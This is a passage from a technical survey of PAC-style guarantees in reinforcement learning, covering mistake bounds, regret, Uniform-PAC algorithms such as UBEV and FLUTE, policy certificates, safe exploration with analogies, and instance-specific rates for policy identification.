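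The luck is harder to handle because a single reward enters the losses of many successive steps. Strehl and Littman rewrite the total as a weighted sum of one-step deviations, each with mean zero given everything before it. The weights are at most 1/(1−γ), so a martingale version of Hoeffding's inequality applies. The end of the run adds a small error, because the last few losses compare an optimal value over an infinite future with rewards that stop when the run ends.

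In the running example, about six million steps are enough for the luck to average out, but the mistakes take far longer to average out. With R-MAX's bound of 3.5 × 10^13 mistakes, n has to be about 3.5 × 10^15, or about 110 years at a million steps per second.

Average loss takes the size of mistakes into account. But it still compares the agent with the best the agent could do from its current state, so going through the wrong door adds almost nothing to the average over a long run. The measure also allows a permanent loss of just under ε.

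### Regret against mistake counts

Regret is the total reward the agent loses compared with the optimal policy. Behind the wrong door it grows by 0.9 per step forever, so theorems about regret on a single run must exclude such traps, typically by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Most work since 2017 instead divides experience into undiscounted episodes of H steps and resets the agent after each one, so a trap lasts only until the episode ends.

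The loss Δ_k of episode k is the highest possible expected total reward minus the expected total reward of the agent's policy in that episode. A mistake is an episode with a loss above ε, and regret is the sum of the losses. Three hypothetical agents show how much the two measures can differ.

| Loss in episode k | Regret after a million episodes | Mistakes ever, ε = 0.1 | Mistakes ever, ε = 0.01 |
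|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if k is a square number, otherwise 0 | 1,000 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.05 always | 50,000 | 0 | no limit |
| 1/√k | about 2,000 | 99 | 9,999 |

The agent in the top row comes from *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021). Its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, which is the best possible rate in the worst case, yet it never stops making the largest possible mistake. The agent with a constant loss of 0.05 makes no mistakes at ε = 0.1, but its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

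Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite mistake bound for small ε and slowly growing *expected* regret in every two-action bandit. Suppose a familiar action succeeds with probability 0.55 and a doubtful one with probability 0.5. To keep its mistakes finite, the agent must at some point give up on the doubtful action, say after 20 trials. If the doubtful action really succeeds with probability 0.6, each success or failure in those trials is at least 0.8 times as likely as before, so the probability of giving up is at least 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, of what it was. In the runs where the agent gives up, it loses an average of 0.05 in reward per round forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

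The conflict disappears if the regret bound may also fail with some probability δ. But an ordinary PAC bound still gives a poor regret bound. Suppose an agent makes at most 1/ε² mistakes, losing up to 10 on each, and loses up to ε in every other episode. Over a million episodes, the regret bound is smallest at ε = 0.027, where it is about 41,000. In general the bound grows with the 2/3 power of the number of episodes T, and the designer has to know T in advance to choose ε.

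### Uniform-PAC

The agent with a loss of 1/√k does well on both measures because its mistakes are limited at every ε. Dann and colleagues turned this property into a definition. Let N_ε be the number of episodes with a loss above ε. An algorithm is Uniform-PAC for δ if

$$\Pr\big(\text{there is an } \epsilon > 0 \text{ with } N_\epsilon > F(S,A,H,1/\epsilon,\ln(1/\delta))\big) \le \delta$$

for some polynomial F. An ordinary PAC algorithm takes ε as an input and guarantees a limit on N_ε for that ε alone. A Uniform-PAC algorithm does not take ε as an input, and in at least a fraction 1−δ of runs all the limits hold together.

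The loss per episode tends to zero because only finitely many episodes have a loss above 0.1, only finitely many have a loss above 0.01, and so on for every positive threshold.

Suppose that, for every ε, at most C/ε² episodes lose more than ε. Then the k-th largest loss is at most √(C/k), since otherwise k episodes would lose more than some ε above √(C/k), which the assumption rules out. The regret over T episodes is therefore at most the sum of √(C/k) for k from 1 to T, which is less than 2√(CT). For C = 1 and a million episodes, this bound is 2,000, compared with 41,000 from the ordinary bound. The published theorem also includes logarithms and an additional term in 1/ε, but its proof uses the same idea with an integral.

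### Confidence intervals that hold forever

Earlier PAC algorithms such as MBIE, MoRmax, UCRL-γ, Delayed Q-learning and Median-PAC are not Uniform-PAC, because they need ε in advance and eventually stop improving. Letting them keep learning would not make them Uniform-PAC, because their confidence intervals are valid only for a finite number of updates. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the frequency of heads in n tosses of a fair coin repeatedly deviates from 0.5 by about √(ln ln n/(2n)), however large n gets. Any interval whose width is a fixed multiple of 1/√n therefore fails to contain the true value infinitely often.

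Regret algorithms that learn forever have the opposite problem. Their confidence intervals scale as √(ln k/n), where k is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. When the agent stops trying an action, n stays fixed while k grows, so the interval widens until the agent tries the action again, and this cycle never ends. Ignoring constants, an action that is worse by 0.1 gets about 1,400 trials in the first million episodes and 2,800 in the first trillion.

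The solution is an interval that depends on n but not on k, and that is still wide enough to hold at every n. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses the width

$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln n + \ln(18SAH/\delta)}{n}}$$

For a two-action bandit with δ = 0.05, φ falls below 0.1 after about 1,050 trials. If the worse action's average is close to its true mean by then, the agent never tries it again. Allowing a failure probability proportional to 1/n² at each count n also gives intervals that hold forever, but the formula for their width then contains ln n instead of ln ln n. At a million trials, ln n is 13.8 and ln ln n is 2.6.

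Before each episode a UBEV agent plans backwards from the last step, adding a bonus of φ for the reward and (H−t)φ for the value of the next state at step t. It uses all its data and updates its policy after every episode. Leaving out logarithms, the number of mistakes is at most of the order of

$$\frac{SAH^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\min\{1+\epsilon S^2A,\;S\}$$

for every ε at once. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the last factor is 10, and the bound is about 2 × 10^8 episodes. Once ε is below 1/(S²A), which is 0.005 here, the bound grows linearly with S and is within a factor of H of the best possible.

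Dann and colleagues compared UBEV with nearly a dozen other algorithms on random MDPs with 5, 50 and 200 states. They had to divide the waiting times in MoRmax and Delayed Q-learning by 1,000, because with the prescribed values neither would have updated its policy once in ten million episodes, even with five states. UBEV learned much faster than a version of a leading regret algorithm that differed essentially only in using confidence intervals with a ln k term. UBEV's guarantee covers only learning in episodes, and the 2017 paper left open an extension to unbroken runs.

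A Uniform-PAC agent can still behave badly late in a run. The definition limits how many episodes can have a loss above, say, 0.1, but not when they occur, so they could come after a billion good episodes. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection and proposes bounding the loss in each round by an amount that shrinks over time.

### Announcing how good the next episode will be

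*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) makes late mistakes visible by requiring the algorithm to state, before each episode k, an interval for its expected return and an upper limit ε_k on its loss. With probability at least 1−δ, every statement in the run must be true. An algorithm could meet this condition by always announcing the largest possible loss, so the definition also limits either the sum of the ε_k or the number of episodes in which ε_k exceeds any given ε. The limit on the number of episodes makes the algorithm Uniform-PAC, because the true loss is never larger than ε_k.

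Optimistic algorithms already compute an upper estimate of the best achievable value. The new algorithm, ORLC, also computes a lower estimate of the value of its current policy and outputs the difference between the two estimates.

The valley illustrates this, although the published definition is for episodes. Suppose the agent knows the ridge and has reached it in 50 of 100 attempts. MBIE's interval puts the chance of success between 0.31 and 0.69, which makes moving worth between 7.33 and 8.62. The agent can therefore guarantee that it will lose at most 1.29. The true loss is zero, because moving is optimal, but the agent doesn't yet have enough data to establish that. After 10,000 attempts with the same success rate, the limit falls to about 0.12.

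The lower estimate also improves learning. A tight bonus depends on the variance of the next state's optimal value, which the agent does not know. The upper and lower estimates enclose that value, so the agent can use their difference to set how much to add to the bonus for this uncertainty. ORLC's bound is on the order of SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε when the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode. For ε below about 1/(SH), this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

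Dann and colleagues tested a second algorithm in a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and rewards that depended on a description of each customer. Halfway through four million episodes, they changed the mix of customers. The losses jumped, and so did the announced limits, even though the agent never observed its losses. The correlation between the losses and the limits was 0.94.

In a hospital, a doctor could take over whenever the announced limit is too high. A KWIK learner's "I don't know" gives a similar warning, but only for one accuracy chosen in advance. The limits apply to the expected return, so they do not predict any particular patient's outcome.

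### Uniform guarantees without a table

Linear models, which are used in larger worlds, have the same problem with ln k. The standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits fits one regression to all its past data, and its confidence bound contains ln k because the data set keeps growing. Jiafan He and colleagues therefore divide the data into levels. An observation goes into level l if its direction is still uncertain by more than 2^(−l), judged by the data already in that level. Each one reduces the uncertainty, so in d dimensions level l can hold only about d·4^l observations, ignoring logarithms. For d = 3, that is about 192 observations in level 3 and 3,000 in level 5. Each level's confidence bound depends on this limit, not on the number of episodes. The agent computes an optimistic estimate from each level and uses the lowest.

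Their algorithm FLUTE applies this to MDPs in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. For every ε, it makes at most about d³H⁵/ε² mistakes, up to logarithmic factors. Wu, He and Gu (2023), in *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension*, extend the method of levels to general classes of transition models. Their bound is on the order of H³d_K d_E/ε², where d_E is the eluder dimension and d_K measures how many functions are needed to approximate the class. Both bounds require the true environment to be in the class. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, lists finding Uniform-PAC bounds for kernel methods and very large networks, under conditions that one can check from data, as an open problem.

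*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) adds a constraint, such as a limit on cost or risk, that the best policy must satisfy. The proved bound grows faster than 1/ε⁶. The agent converges to an optimal policy that satisfies the constraint, but it may violate the constraint while learning.

### Exploring without falling in

If a single violation would be a disaster, the agent has to avoid it from the first step, which requires prior knowledge. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) work out how much prior knowledge is needed in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*. Their standard example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope just above the ground before crossing between two buildings.

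In the Safe-PAC-MDP setting, dangerous actions have negative rewards, and the agent knows all the rewards but not the transition probabilities. For example, it knows that falling is bad but not which movements lead to a fall. An algorithm is Safe-PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1−δ, it never takes a dangerous action in an endless run and makes only polynomially many mistakes. The printed definition reverses the inequality for a mistake. Limiting the risk on each step would not be enough, because with a risk of one in a million per step, the agent would almost certainly have an accident within ten million steps.

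The proof rests on five assumptions.

1. The agent starts with a set of state-action pairs that it knows to be safe, and it can move around freely within this set. Otherwise no first step could be safe.
2. The full safe region contains only pairs from which the agent can return to the starting set without danger, and it can reach every part of the region safely.
3. Journeys within any such region take a polynomial number of steps.
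4. The agent knows a number τ such that every possible transition has probability at least τ. With τ = 0.05, it has less than a one in a thousand chance of missing a given outcome in 135 trials.
5. For every unfamiliar pair on the way back from a new action, the known safe set contains a pair that behaves almost identically, with transition probabilities that differ by at most τ/4 in total. The agent also has a table of these similarities.

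The analogies are the strongest requirement. The walker can learn about the high rope only because it knows in advance that the low rope behaves the same way. Without the last assumption, the agent might be unable to prove that a good action is safe, and would then avoid it forever.

Roderick and colleagues say that only contrived worlds violate the polynomial travel time condition. Their example, a random walk with equal chances of moving forward and back, doesn't violate it, because the walk covers a distance of n in about n² steps. A violation requires a backward drift that no policy can overcome. If every action moves the agent back with probability 3/4 and forward with probability 1/4, crossing a row of 20 states takes about 3.5 billion steps on average.

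Their algorithm, ASE, plans optimistically like MBIE. If every pair on the planned route is provably safe, the agent follows the plan. Otherwise it tries safe pairs analogous to the unproven ones until it can prove the route safe or finds a better plan. With constants set to 1, short travel times and τ above 0.0005, the bound for the running example is about 2.5 × 10^13 mistakes, close to R-MAX's.

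The main drawback of safety is a lower benchmark, because the proof compares the agent with the best policy that stays inside the safe region. An agent facing the two doors could not come back through either, so it would open neither and miss the good room as well as the poor one.

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in a simulated grid with islands surrounded by dangerous cells. ASE reached no unsafe states, while MBIE reached 85 on average, random exploration 915 and R-MAX 5,016, even though all three could use the analogies. ASE also took far fewer suboptimal actions than versions of the other algorithms restricted to provably safe actions.

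### "PAC" as one good policy

The most common meaning of "PAC" in reinforcement learning is again close to Fiechter's. In Steier's survey and in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann, 2022), an algorithm is (ε,δ)-PAC if it runs for some number of episodes, stops, and returns a policy that is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1−δ. Rewards earned before it stops don't count. He et al. use the same label for a limit on the number of bad episodes, so a reader has to check which meaning a theorem uses.

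The two meanings are connected when learning is divided into episodes. An agent that finds a good policy after N episodes and follows it forever makes at most N mistakes. Conversely, an agent that makes at most F mistakes can run for 20F episodes and return a policy picked at random from those it used, which is near-optimal with a probability of at least 95%. Picking at random also works for an agent with low regret. The agent that fails in every square-numbered episode never stops making mistakes, but a policy picked at random from its first million has only a one in a thousand chance of being bad.

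For this kind of guarantee, the best possible worst-case number of episodes is, up to logarithms,

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

This holds for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the transition probabilities may differ at each of the H steps. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about six million episodes. If the probabilities are the same at every step, the exponent of H drops to 2 and the number to about 600,000, because the agent can pool its data from different steps.

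### Rates for one particular world

Worst-case rates are the same for easy and hard worlds of equal size, so researchers have recently studied how many episodes an agent needs in a particular world. Tirinzoni and colleagues bound this number for an optimistic algorithm in terms of how much worse the alternatives are than the best choice and how rarely the agent reaches each state.

Optimism can be a poor way to practise. Suppose two routes lead to a state where the agent still has to compare two actions. The route with more reward gets there one time in a hundred, and the other always does. An optimistic agent prefers the rewarding route and may need a hundred times as many episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues showed earlier that no algorithm with low regret can have the best possible rate in every world. Tirinzoni and colleagues also show that the usual conversion from regret to a returned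 policy can fail for rates specific to each world, by constructing a world where it predicts fewer episodes than any correct algorithm needs.

*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an algorithm, PIPS, that reaches the best rate for each world as δ goes to zero. Any correct algorithm needs on average at least

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_M}\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

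episodes in a world M. Here Γ_M is the information per episode that the best exploration policy gains against the most confusing alternative, meaning a world with a different optimal policy. In the simplest case, one state and two actions whose rewards have variance 1 and means that differ by g, Γ_M is g²/8. With δ = 0.05, a difference of 0.5 requires at least 68 episodes and a difference of 0.1 about 1,700.

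After each episode, a PIPS agent finds the policy that is best according to its data. It then draws random worlds from its beliefs until it finds one in which that policy is not optimal, and explores where that world and its estimated world would produce different data. An earlier method, PEDEL, must list every deterministic policy, about 10^30 of them with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps. PIPS needs on the order of S²AH operations per episode, or 2,000 in this example. The proof of optimality assumes normally distributed rewards and a single optimal policy, and covers the search for that exact policy. For finding a policy within a margin ε > 0 of optimal, the paper only proposes a modified algorithm.
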